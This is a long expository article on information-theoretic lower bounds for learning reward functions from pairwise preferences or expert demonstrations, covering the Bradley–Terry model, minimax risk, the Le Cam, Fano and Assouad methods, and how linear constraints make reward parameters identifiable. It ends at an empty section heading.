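# Information-theoretic lower bounds for learning reward functions from preferences or demonstrations

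## What is being learned, from what data, and what a lower bound says

Reward learning is the problem of inferring a reward function, a rule that scores each thing an agent might do, from evidence about what someone wants. The evidence usually comes as preferences, where a person looks at two options and picks the better one, or as demonstrations, where an expert performs the task while the learner watches. An information-theoretic lower bound is a theorem about the minimum amount of this evidence that any method needs. In a typical bound, no algorithm with fewer than n comparisons can recover the reward to a given accuracy on every problem in some class.

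The usual statistical model of preferences goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Ng and Russell (2000) gave learning from demonstrations its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and observed that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) later proved sharp lower bounds for scoring items from pairwise comparisons in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) gave the first such bound for the set of all rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

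These theorems matter for AI because developers now train language models on inferred rewards. In the standard process, described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers), fit a reward model to human judgements about pairs of answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody can write down the true reward the way a video game designer writes a scoring rule, so it has to be inferred, and any error in the inferred reward becomes part of what the language model learns to pursue. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which the true reward rose at first during reinforcement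 learning and then fell. A lower bound identifies the part of the error that no algorithm can remove without more data, better-chosen comparisons or stronger assumptions.

### States, actions and rewards

A decision problem has states s, the situations an agent can be in, and actions a, the things it can do there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. After the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with transition probability p(s′|s,a). The process stops after H steps, where H is called the horizon. A policy's value is its average total reward, and an optimal policy has the highest value. For a language model, the state can be the prompt and the action the whole response. Then H = 1 and there are no transitions to model, which is why much of the theory of preferences starts with this case.

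Most of the bounds assume that the reward is linear in known features:

r(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a).

The vector φ(s,a) contains d numbers describing the action in that state, and the reward parameter θ contains their unknown weights. Suppose the features of a response are its accuracy and its politeness, each between 0 and 1, and θ = (3, 1). A response with features (0.9, 0.2) has a reward of 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9, and one with features (0.5, 1) has a reward of 2.5. The choice of the vectors φ(s,a) is called the feature basis. Zhu and colleagues explain that in a language model, φ usually comes from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, so θ acts as a new last layer. They hold φ fixed to make the analysis tractable, although in practice developers may keep training it. In the simplest case, each of d items has its own score, and the reward parameter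 is the list of scores, usually written w.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who sees actions a₁ and a₀ in state s prefers a₁ with probability

σ(r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function.

The judge picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. When the rewards are equal, the judge picks each response half the time. The two responses above differ by 0.4, so the judge picks the more accurate one about 60% of the time. The formula can be derived by assuming that the judge perceives each reward with random noise added and picks the response whose noisy reward is larger. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic function.

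With a linear reward, the preference probability depends on θ only through ⟨θ,x⟩, where x = φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₀) is the difference of the two feature vectors. Each comparison therefore gives information about θ only along the direction of x. The data covariance Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the compared pairs, and it describes which directions the comparisons cover and how strongly. The data norm of a vector v is √(vᵀΣv). If v is the error in an estimate of θ, its data norm is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. If the developers compare only equally polite responses, the politeness entry of every x is zero, so an error in the weight on politeness has no effect on the data norm.

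Whether such a blind spot does harm depends on what the learner does next. Coverage describes how informative the data are about the directions that matter for the best policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example with two responses, which it attributes to Foster and colleagues. The model that generates the responses almost never produces the better one, so the sample may not contain it, and the number of samples needed can be exponentially large.

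Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, which requires an assumption about how the expert behaves. An optimal expert always takes an action that leads to the highest total reward. A noisy expert takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. The common model of a noisy expert makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(β·A*(s,a)), where A*(s,a) is the long-run reward of taking action a minus that of taking the best action. A large β describes a nearly perfect expert, and a β close to zero describes one who picks almost at random. With two responses, one step and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so in that case a demonstration by the noisy expert carries the same information as a comparison.

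Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that in the limit of unlimited data, comparisons with logistic noise determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, whereas a judge who errs more often on close calls also reveals how close the options are. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of noise lack this property.

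### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the worst case

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm needs at most a certain number of samples, while a lower bound shows that every algorithm, including those not yet invented, needs at least a certain number.

The quantity behind most lower bounds is the minimax risk. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, define it as

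inf over estimators θ̂ of [ sup over parameters θ of E_θ ℓ(θ, θ̂) ],

which is easiest to read from the inside out. Fix an estimator and a true θ, and average the error ℓ over the random data. Then let θ vary and keep the worst case for that estimator. Finally choose the estimator whose worst case is mildest.

A lower bound has to refer to the worst case because no useful bound can hold for each θ separately. An algorithm that ignores the data and always answers θ = (3, 1) has no error when (3, 1) is the truth. "Every algorithm fails" therefore means that for every algorithm there is at least one problem in the class on which it fails. That problem may differ between algorithms, and a typical problem may be much easier. Enlarging the class cannot make the worst case easier, so a bound for linear rewards also holds for any richer family that contains them, such as rewards from a neural network,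 provided the data and the error measure stay the same.

When the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, they determine how fast the best achievable error shrinks with more data. For d items and n comparisons, Shah and colleagues showed that the squared error in the data norm is at least a constant times d/n for any estimator, once n is large enough. They also showed that maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed answers most probable, achieves a constant times d/n. The constants depend on the range of the scores. Halving the unsquared error therefore takes about four times as many comparisons, whatever the method.

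Proofs of lower bounds need a measure of how hard it is to tell two explanations of the data apart. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If P and Q are two probability distributions over the possible observations y,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over data drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the data's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and infinite when P sometimes produces an observation that Q rules out. The divergence adds across independent samples, so n independent comparisons of the same pair have n times the divergence of one.

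A proof then sets up a hard instance family, a finite set of problems that need different answers but generate nearly the same data. When the answer is a parameter, the family is often a packing, which is a set of parameters at least some fixed distance from one another. An estimate within less than half that distance of the true parameter would reveal which member of the packing it is. If the data contain too little information to identify the member, no estimator can be that accurate. Scarlett and Cevher call the choice of the family "somewhat of an art", because its members must be similar enough that the data barely distinguish them, but far enough apart that confusing them causes a large error.

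### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Suppose two responses to the same prompt, A and B, score 1 and 0 under one candidate reward and 6 and 5 under another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers A with probability 0.73 in both cases. The two rewards therefore give the same data distribution, so the KL divergence is zero and even unlimited data could not be used to tell them apart. This means the reward parameter is not identifiable. The usual fix is to constrain it. Shah and colleagues, and later Zhu and colleagues, require its entries to sum to zero, which turns both candidates into (0.5, −0.5). Zeng and colleagues mention another constraint, which is to fix the reward of one reference action. With more than two items, the comparisons must also link all the items, directly or through others. Otherwise, the scores of one group can shift relative to another's without changing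 the data distribution.

Now let the candidates be "A is better by 0.1" and "B is better by 0.1". The judge prefers A 52.5% of the time under the first and 47.5% under the second. These distributions differ, so enough data will distinguish the candidates, but the divergence is only about 0.005 per comparison, or 0.5 for a hundred. The best possible rule in this example is to go with the majority, which is wrong about 31% of the time after 100 comparisons. Reducing that to 5% takes about 1,100 comparisons. If the gap is 0.01 instead of 0.1, it takes about 108,000, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap. Since no rule does better here, these figures are both upper and lower bounds.

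Large gaps can be as hard to estimate as small ones. If A is better by 10, the judge picks B about once in 22,000 comparisons; if A is better by 11, about once in 60,000. In either case, a learner with a thousand comparisons will very likely see no vote for B. For this reason, Shah and colleagues assume a known limit on the size of the scores, and they show that the minimax error is infinite without one.

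Demonstrations raise the same two problems in different proportions. An optimal expert who must choose between A and B picks A every time, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 5, so no number of demonstrations reveals which. A noisy expert with β = 1 picks A 52.5% of the time in the first case and 99.3% in the second, and ten demonstrations are usually enough to tell them apart. If an optimal expert has a single best action in a one-step problem, demonstrations after the first add no information. Sample size starts to matter over longer horizons, where whether the expert's choice is optimal under a given reward depends on where each action leads. The learner then has to estimate the transition probabilities too, so Metelli and colleagues let it sample the environment as well as the expert.

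More samples solve a shortage of data, but they do not help when a parameter is not identifiable. That problem requires a constraint, another kind of data, or a less ambitious goal. If two members of a proof's hard instance family generate identical data, the proof shows non-identifiability. The argument holds for any sample size n, so it does not show how the error falls as n grows. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of various kinds would determine, and left the amount of information in a finite data set to future work. Sample-complexity bounds address the finite-data question.

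### What counts as the right answer

In the example with scores (1, 0) and (6, 5), the data identify the difference between the two responses' scores, and that A is the better response, but not the scores themselves. Skalse and colleagues generalize this to the rule that data suffice for a given use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result in that use. A lower bound therefore means little unless its target is stated, and four targets are common.

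The most demanding target is the parameter itself, and even then the achievable error depends on how it is measured. For d items and n comparisons, Shah and colleagues obtain a squared error of order d/n in the data norm, but at least of order d²/n in Euclidean distance, whichever pairs are compared. With 100 items, the two differ by a factor of 100, up to constants, for the same scores and data.

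A second possible target is the reward difference between two options, which is all a comparison depends on. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a guarantee on how often the error in the learned difference is smaller than the true difference. An error that small cannot reverse the order of the pair.

When the data are demonstrations by an optimal expert, the learner may aim to recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Metelli and colleagues show that recovering the whole set to accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires on the order of (H³SA/ε²)·(log(1/δ) + S) samples in the worst case, where H is the horizon and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Finding a single reward that explains the expert is a separate task with a different bound.

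The last measure of error is the policy loss, the value given up by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. It is usually the measure that matters most to someone training an AI system, and a small error on the other measures does not guarantee that it is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which the estimated reward converges in the data norm, but the policy that maximises it keeps losing at least 0.1 on average, however large the sample. The policy loss can also be small when the reward is not recovered. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Their guarantee would still hold if the parameter were proved hard to learn.

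## Choosing the proof method: two hypotheses, many hypotheses, or one bit per coordinate

Whatever the bound's target, the proof usually reduces learning to guessing which member of the hard instance family generated the data. An accurate estimate would reveal that member, so the prover shows that the data contain too little information to identify it.

In detail, the prover chooses M reward parameters θ₁, …, θ_M, any two of them at least 2η apart in the chosen error measure. Now draw one of them at random, generate data from it, run the algorithm, and guess the member nearest to the estimate. By the triangle inequality, an estimate within η of the truth always leads to the right guess. A wrong guess therefore means an error of at least η:

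P(error ≥ η) ≥ P(wrong guess).

We must still show that any algorithm often guesses wrong. This step bounds the probability of a wrong guess averaged over the family, and the worst case is at least as bad as the average. For squared error, the minimax risk is therefore at least η² times this average probability.

The methods differ in how many hypotheses they use and in the inequality that limits how well a learner can guess the true one. Robert Fano taught the inequality for many hypotheses in a 1952 course at MIT. Lucien Le Cam published a method for two hypotheses in 1973. *Two New Families of Local Asymptotically Minimax Lower Bounds in Parameter Estimation* (2024) recounts that Patrice Assouad extended Le Cam's method to the corners of a hypercube a decade later.

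### Two hypotheses

For the pair of responses from the previous section, let θ be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and suppose θ is either +0.1 or −0.1. How many comparisons does a learner need to identify θ correctly 95% of the time in both cases?

Le Cam's method starts from an exact formula. If P and Q are the distributions of the data under two equally likely hypotheses, the smallest average error of any test is

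½(1 − TV(P,Q)), where TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

is the total variation distance. The best test looks at the data y and picks the hypothesis under which y is more probable, so it errs with the smaller of the two probabilities. Those smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the same identity for hypotheses with unequal prior weights.

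Total variation is awkward for large samples because it does not add up across comparisons. KL divergence does, so most proofs compute the KL divergence and convert. One conversion is Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). Another is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which implies the convenient form in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025):

average error of any test ≥ ¼·exp(−KL(P‖Q)).

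Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber when the KL divergence is small. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) puts the crossover at a divergence of about 1.6. Once the divergence reaches 2, Pinsker's inequality gives no positive lower bound on the test's error, whereas Bretagnolle–Huber gives one at any finite divergence. Proofs about learners with a very small failure probability therefore use Bretagnolle–Huber.

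The divergence of one comparison is easy to work out. Suppose the reward difference is +Δ or −Δ, and the truth is +Δ. A vote for A has a log-probability ratio of +Δ and a vote for B has one of −Δ. The average is Δ times the excess of votes for A over votes for B, and under the Bradley–Terry model that excess is tanh(Δ/2). So

KL per comparison = Δ·tanh(Δ/2),

which is 0.1 × tanh(0.05), or 0.004996, in the example. For n comparisons the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality becomes

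0.05 ≥ ¼·exp(−0.004996 n), so n ≥ log 5 / 0.004996 = 322.2.

The learner needs at least 323 comparisons. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (Ma, Verchand and Samworth, 2024) keeps the square root instead of simplifying it, so an error probability of δ requires a divergence of at least log(1/(4δ(1−δ))). This raises the minimum to 333 comparisons.

The calculation also covers learners that choose each question based on earlier answers. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* uses the chain rule to write the total divergence as an expected sum with one term per answer, each conditioned on everything before that answer.

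### Why the bound is three times too low

The lower bound of 323 comparisons is correct, but it is low by a factor of 3.3. Majority vote, the best rule in this example, needs about 1,080 comparisons by a normal approximation. After 323 comparisons, it is still wrong about 18% of the time.

The proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality shows where that factor goes. Define the overlap of the two distributions as ρ = Σ_y √(P(y)Q(y)), which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if no data set is possible under both. The proof has two steps:

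TV ≤ √(1 − ρ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and
ρ ≥ e^(−KL/2), by Jensen's inequality.

In this example, we can skip the second step and compute the overlap ρ directly. It equals 1/cosh(0.05) for one comparison and the nth power of that value for n comparisons. Using the exact overlap raises the requirement from 333 comparisons to 665, so Jensen's inequality weakens the bound by a factor of two. The Cauchy–Schwarz step accounts for the remaining gap, from 665 to about 1,080.

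Jensen's inequality weakens the bound because it replaces a fluctuating quantity with its mean. After 323 comparisons, the log-probability ratio in favour of the truth has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the data often favour the wrong hypothesis. The KL divergence doesn't capture this variation because it measures only the mean.

For very small error probabilities, the factor approaches four because the best test's error shrinks exponentially at a rate called the Chernoff information, which here is about 0.00125 per comparison, a quarter of the KL divergence. At finite sample sizes, the number of samples needed to distinguish two equally likely hypotheses is log(1/δ) divided by the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − ρ, up to constant factors and under mild conditions (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024, *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*).

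A proof that uses KL divergence can still give a better bound than 323 comparisons. Processing data can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, and Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, build their proofs on this data-processing inequality. Here, the proof reduces all n answers to the learner's verdict, "A is better" or "B is better". The verdict is "A is better" at least 95% of the time under one hypothesis and at most 5% under the other, so its two distributions have a divergence of at least 0.9 × log 19, or 2.65. The divergence for the full data must be at least as large, which requires at least 531 comparisons.

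Bretagnolle–Huber, the exact overlap and the data-processing inequality all give lower bounds on the number of comparisons that grow as 1/Δ² for small gaps, as the majority vote's requirement does, and as log(1/δ) for small error probabilities. Pinsker's inequality gives the same dependence on Δ, but in this example its bound never exceeds about 400 comparisons, however small δ is.

The main strength of the two-point method is that it shows how the error depends on the failure probability δ, which a bound on the average error cannot do. Ma and colleagues illustrate this by estimating a mean from n samples with variance σ². The sample mean has the best possible expected squared error, σ²/n. Yet for small δ there are distributions for which its squared error exceeds σ²/(e·n·δ) with probability at least δ. A more robust estimator, the median of several group means, keeps the squared error within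 a constant times σ²·log(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The difference is large at δ = 0.001, but the expected error does not reveal it.

### Many hypotheses

Now suppose there are 100 prompts, each with its own pair of responses and its own unknown reward difference θ_j. The learner has n comparisons in total and wants the root-mean-square error over the 100 differences to be below 0.1. If each pair gets the same number of comparisons, this root-mean-square error is the data norm of the error.

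The two-point method gives a weak bound here. The natural choice is to set every difference to +0.1 under one hypothesis and to −0.1 under the other. Every comparison then has the same divergence as before, so the bound is again 333 comparisons, or about three per pair. The bound is weak because the learner has only one bit to identify and can combine the answers from all 100 pairs to do so.

Fano's inequality deals with larger families. If V is the index of the true member, drawn uniformly from M possibilities, and Y is the data, then

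P(wrong guess) ≥ 1 − (I(V;Y) + log 2) / log M.

The mutual information I(V;Y) measures how much the data Y reveal about V. It is at most the average KL divergence from the members' data distributions to any single reference distribution Q.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof. If the data came from Q, they would be independent of V, so any guess of V would be right with probability exactly 1/M. Let p be the average probability that the guess is right with the real data. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between Bernoulli distributions with parameters p and 1/M is at most the average divergence between the real data and Q. The Bernoulli divergence is also at least p·log M − log 2, and rearranging gives Fano's inequality.

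To use it, the prover needs many parameters that are far apart, and the Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees that they exist. The prover lists all 2^d strings of d signs, picks one, removes every string that differs from it in fewer than d/4 places, and repeats with the rest. Each pick removes at most a fraction e^(-d/8) of the original strings, so the prover can pick at least e^(d/8) strings, any two of which differ in at least d/4 places. For d = 100, that is at least about 268,000 strings, any two of which differ in at least 25 places. Shah and colleagues use a variant with a minimum difference of 0.01d places, which gives a set that grows roughly as e^(0.3d).

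Let each string define a reward, with θ_j = +0.2 or −0.2 according to its jth sign. Two members then differ by 0.4 in at least 25 of the 100 pairs, which makes their root-mean-square distance at least 0.2. An estimate with an error below 0.1 would identify the member. For the reference Q, take a judge who answers by tossing a fair coin. The divergence from that judge is at most Δ²/8 per comparison, or 0.005. Fano's inequality then limits the probability of a correct guess to

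(0.005 n + 0.693) / 12.5,

and reaching 95% takes at least 2,237 comparisons. The bound has grown in proportion to d, apart from the small log 2 term. The learner must extract about d/8 units of information, and each comparison provides at most 0.005.

The true requirement is higher still. Maximum likelihood estimates a small reward difference from m comparisons with a variance of about 4/m, so an error of 0.1 takes around 400 comparisons per pair, or 40,000 in all. The bound is too low by a factor of about 18, mostly because of loose constants in the packing, but it grows with d at the correct rate.

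Fano's inequality has the opposite weakness to the two-point method, because its bound barely changes with the confidence level. The table shows each method's lower bound on the number of comparisons for the same 100 pairs and the same accuracy.

| Allowed probability of failure | Two-point method | Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 333 | 2,237 |
| One in a million | 2,488 | 2,362 |

The effect is stronger with two hypotheses. When M = 2, Fano's inequality gives a bound of zero or less. Scarlett and Cevher provide a version for this case that uses the entropy of the error probability. In the two-response example, its lower bound is 397 comparisons for 5% error but only 556 for zero error, which no finite number of comparisons can achieve. Pensia and colleagues studied a related problem in which two hypotheses have unequal prior probabilities. They found Fano's inequality too loose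 for some ranges of small error and needed a different argument.

A proof can therefore use both methods to establish both kinds of dependence. In several of the problems that Ma and colleagues study, the best achievable error is the sum of a term for the confidence level and a term for the overall difficulty of the problem. They use two-point arguments for the confidence term and Fano's or Assouad's method for the other. Two separate lower bounds imply a lower bound of half their sum, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. In the example, this gives a requirement of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for a root-mean-square error of ε. The factor log(1/δ) + S in the bound by Metelli and colleagues is also a sum of two such terms, and their proof treats them as separate regimes.

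### One bit per coordinate

Assouad's lemma gives the factor d without a packing. It uses all 2^d vectors θ whose coordinates are each +Δ or −Δ, and it requires an error that is a sum over coordinates, such as squared error. If the estimate of θ_j has the wrong sign, it is off by at least Δ, so the total squared error is at least Δ² times the number of wrong signs.

Finding each sign is a two-hypothesis problem. Even a learner who knew all the other signs would err on the jth with an average probability of at least ½(1 − TV_j), where TV_j is the total variation distance between the data with θ_j = +Δ and the data with θ_j = −Δ. Adding up the coordinates gives

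expected total squared error ≥ Δ² · Σ_j ½(1 − TV_j),

when the signs are random, and so also in the worst case. *Optimal rates of convergence for covariance matrix estimation* (2010) breaks the lemma into three factors. They are essentially the cost of one wrong coordinate, the number of coordinates, and the overlap between neighbouring distributions. Its proof uses Assouad's lemma for one part of a bound and a two-point argument for another.

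In the example with d pairs, each pair gets n/d comparisons, so TV_j is at most ½Δ√(n/d) by Pinsker's inequality. Choosing the separation Δ = (4/3)·√(d/n) gives the strongest lower bound, 0.296·d/n, on the expected squared error averaged over the pairs. With 100 pairs, reducing this error to 0.01 takes at least 2,963 comparisons.

Fano's inequality with the packing above gives a lower bound of about d/(16n) on the same quantity when d is large, which is nearly five times weaker. It gives no useful bound for very small d, because log 2 is then as large as log M. Assouad's lemma holds for every d, and with d = 1 it is the two-point method.

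Assouad's lemma works less well when the error is not a sum. Suppose the differences are all ±0.1 and the learner must get all 100 signs right with 95% probability. Each sign can be wrong only about once in 2,000 attempts, so the majority vote needs roughly 4,300 comparisons per pair instead of 1,080. A bound on the expected number of wrong signs does not directly account for these extra comparisons. The lemma also bounds an expectation, not a probability of failure, although Ma and colleagues prove a theorem that converts bounds of this kind.

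The one-bit-per-coordinate method also requires every sign string to be an allowed reward. If only one of the 100 pairs has a nonzero difference and the learner has to find it, most of the hypercube is outside the class. Fano's inequality still applies because it doesn't require the family to include every sign string. Scarlett and Cevher's running example is a family of this kind, in which one entry is +Δ or −Δ and the rest are zero, giving 2d members. With Δ = 0.1 and the comparisons fixed in advance, a comparison is informative only if it concerns the right pair, so the average information per comparison falls by a factor of 100. Identifying the pair and its sign with 95% probability then takes at least about 347,000 comparisons. For large d, this lower bound grows as d·log d, where the logarithm comes from the number of candidate pairs.

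Scarlett and Cevher also describe a version of Fano's inequality that needs no packing. A guess counts as correct if it is close to the true member, and log(M/N) replaces log M, where N is the largest number of members close to any one member. The prover can then use the whole hypercube or set of sparse vectors. In their sparse regression example, this avoids a difficult probabilistic construction and gives the same result up to constants.

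Le Cam's method extends from two single distributions to two mixtures of distributions. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) explains that this extension yields both the two-point method and Assouad's lemma. It does not yield the classical Fano inequality, which uses KL divergence instead of total variation. The paper's framework covers all three methods, including for learners that choose their data as they go.

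### Choosing the separation

Each of these proofs has a free parameter, the distance Δ between the hypotheses. Increasing Δ makes a wrong guess produce a larger error, but it also makes the hypotheses easier to distinguish using the data, so wrong guesses become rarer. The lower bound is therefore weak if Δ is too large or too small.

The table shows the trade-off for a single pair with 1,000 comparisons. The bound on the expected squared error is Δ² times the error probability of the best test, computed here with a normal approximation.

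| Separation ±Δ | Error of the best test | Bound on expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 0.00004 |
| 0.03 | 32% | 0.00029 |
| 0.075 | 12% | 0.00066 |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 0.00057 |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 0.00003 |

The bound is largest near Δ = 0.075, where the test still fails about one time in eight. For comparison, maximum likelihood has an expected squared error of about 0.004. The exact optimum matters little, and *Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) gives the usual rule of choosing the largest separation that keeps the testing error above a positive constant. Using Bretagnolle–Huber in place of the exact error would give Δ = 0.045 and a smaller bound of 0.00018, which also shrinks as 1/n.

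For one pair, the rule makes Δ proportional to 1/√n, so the hard instances change with the sample size. Rewards of ±0.075 are hard to tell apart with 1,000 comparisons but easy with 100,000. A minimax bound that holds for all n therefore does not mean that any particular reward stays hard to learn as n grows.

With d pairs, the separation can increase to order √(d/n). Under Fano's inequality, the guess will still fail even though the data may carry information proportional to d, because the family has so many members. Under Assouad's lemma, only a share of the comparisons bears on each sign. With either method, Δ² and the bound on the average squared error both grow by a factor of d.

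To bound the sample complexity, the prover works in the other direction. The target accuracy ε determines the separation, and the inequality then gives the number of samples. The figures of 333 and 2,237 come from this calculation.

When the loss is proportional to Δ rather than Δ², as a loss in policy value often is, the same choice gives a bound of order 1/√n. Ren and Xie (2026) prove such a bound in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* for a learner given a fixed dataset with one score for each complete sequence of H actions. In the worst case, this learner loses at least a constant times H²/√n.

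The separation Δ must also fit inside the class of allowed rewards. If reward differences cannot exceed a limit B, neither can Δ, and √(d/n) is small enough only when n is at least of order d/B². This is why Shah and colleagues state their bounds only above a minimum number of comparisons. A size limit only shrinks the hypercube, but a linear constraint, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, excludes most of its corners.

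## Linear constraints and the choice of feature basis

For three items with scores of +Δ or −Δ, none of the eight possible score vectors sums to zero, and for 100 items only about 8% do. A lower-bound proof that requires scores to sum to zero therefore can't use the full hypercube. The constraint is meant to fix the part of θ that comparisons leave undetermined, and whether it does so depends on which part that is.

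### Directions that comparisons leave free

A comparison gives information about θ only through ⟨θ,x⟩, so if a vector v satisfies ⟨v,x⟩ = 0 for every compared pair, θ and θ + v give every answer the same probability. The data covariance Σ picks out exactly these vectors, because

vᵀΣv = the average of ⟨v,x⟩² over the compared pairs,

and an average of squares is zero only if every square is zero. The vectors with this property form the null space of Σ. There is no other ambiguity. As *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains, the logistic function is strictly increasing, so two parameters give the same choice probabilities precisely when their difference is orthogonal to every feature difference compared. If the feature differences span the whole space, only the zero vector is left in the null space, and θ is identifiable without any constraint.

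When each item has its own score, the features are one-hot, so item i has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Each x then contains a 1, a −1 and zeros, so the null space contains (1, …, 1), the common shift of all the scores. Any v in the null space satisfies ⟨v,x⟩ = 0 for every x, so its entries are equal for any two compared items. If the comparisons connect all the items, all entries of v are therefore equal, and the null space contains only multiples of (1, …, 1). Requiring the scores to sum to zero then removes only this free direction.

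Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that on a connected graph, any constraint bᵀw = 0 identifies the scores, provided the entries of b do not sum to zero. The constraint w₁ = w₂ fails this condition, so it leaves the common shift free, and it also forces the judge to be indifferent between items 1 and 2.

### Where the sum-to-zero constraint fails

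The vector (1, …, 1) has no special role when the features are general. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless assume that the coordinates of θ sum to zero for arbitrary features, and give identifiability as the reason.

Suppose a response has two features, accuracy and politeness, and in every compared pair the more accurate response is also more polite by the same amount. All feature differences x are then multiples of (1,1), so the comparisons only give information about θ₁ + θ₂. The constraint θ₁ + θ₂ = 0 fixes that sum and leaves θ = (t, −t). Then ⟨θ,x⟩ = 0 for every pair, so the model gives each response a probability of 1/2 even if the judge always picks the more accurate one, and the comparisons can't determine t.

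Requiring θ to be orthogonal to the null space of Σ always makes it identifiable. The requirement excludes no preference probabilities, because removing the part of θ that lies in the null space leaves them all unchanged. In the example, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), so the condition is θ₁ = θ₂. Zhu and colleagues mention this condition in a remark, as a case in which their guarantee for the learned policy needs no regularisation term. They also observe that it follows from the sum-to-zero constraint for one-hot features on a connected graph. Their upper bound in the data norm does not need θ to be identifiable, so the counterexample does not affect it. The counterexample does refute the statement that the assumption secures identifiability, and the model also covers fewer judges than it seems to.

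Orthogonality is sufficient but not the only choice. Another remark by Zhu and colleagues has one state and two actions with features (1,1) and (1,0). The difference is (0,1), so

Σ = [0 0; 0 1],

and the null space consists of the multiples of (1,0). Orthogonality would set θ₁ = 0. The sum-to-zero constraint sets θ₁ = −θ₂ instead, and this also determines θ, because the data determine θ₂. In general, a linear constraint identifies θ if the only null-space vector it permits is zero. It excludes no pattern of preferences if every θ can reach the permitted set by adding a null-space vector. The sum-to-zero constraint passes both tests for the difference (0,1) and fails both for (1,1).

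Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, show how to compute the first test for any constraint Cθ = b. They restrict Σ to the directions in which θ can move without breaking the constraint, and check whether the restricted matrix has a zero eigenvalue. If it does, they also require θ to be orthogonal to the remaining directions that don't change the preference probabilities. They prove that the model with this added requirement produces the same preference probabilities as before, each from exactly one θ.

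When items share features, the comparisons can identify reward differences even if the comparison graph is disconnected. Li and Xu give an example with four items whose features are (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0), where the judge compares only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If each item had its own score, these comparisons could not put the two pairs on a common scale. Here the feature differences are (1,1) and (1,−1), up to sign. They span the plane, so the answers identify θ and therefore the reward differences between items the judge did not compare.

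Even when the comparison graph is connected, one constraint is not always enough. Some models define an item's reward as its own score plus a shared weight times a fixed property, such as length. In another of Li and Xu's examples, four items have property values 0, 7, 2 and 1. Raising the shared weight by 1 and lowering each item's own score by its property value leaves every reward unchanged. The null space therefore has two dimensions, and removing both takes two constraints. Li and Xu require the items' own scores to sum to zero, and the products of those scores and the property values to sum to zero as well. Fang and colleagues point out that properties that change between comparisons, such as home advantage in sport, help to avoid the problem.

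A constraint of the form Cθ = 0 cannot fix the scale of θ when the judge's consistency is unknown. In that case the model divides rewards by an unknown temperature τ, and doubling both θ and τ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The doubled θ still satisfies the constraint, since C(2θ) = 2Cθ = 0. *The Missing Coefficients* deals with this by requiring nonnegative weights that sum to one, which doubling would violate. The bounds discussed here assume that the noise level is known, so the problem does not arise.

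### Building a hard instance family inside the constraint

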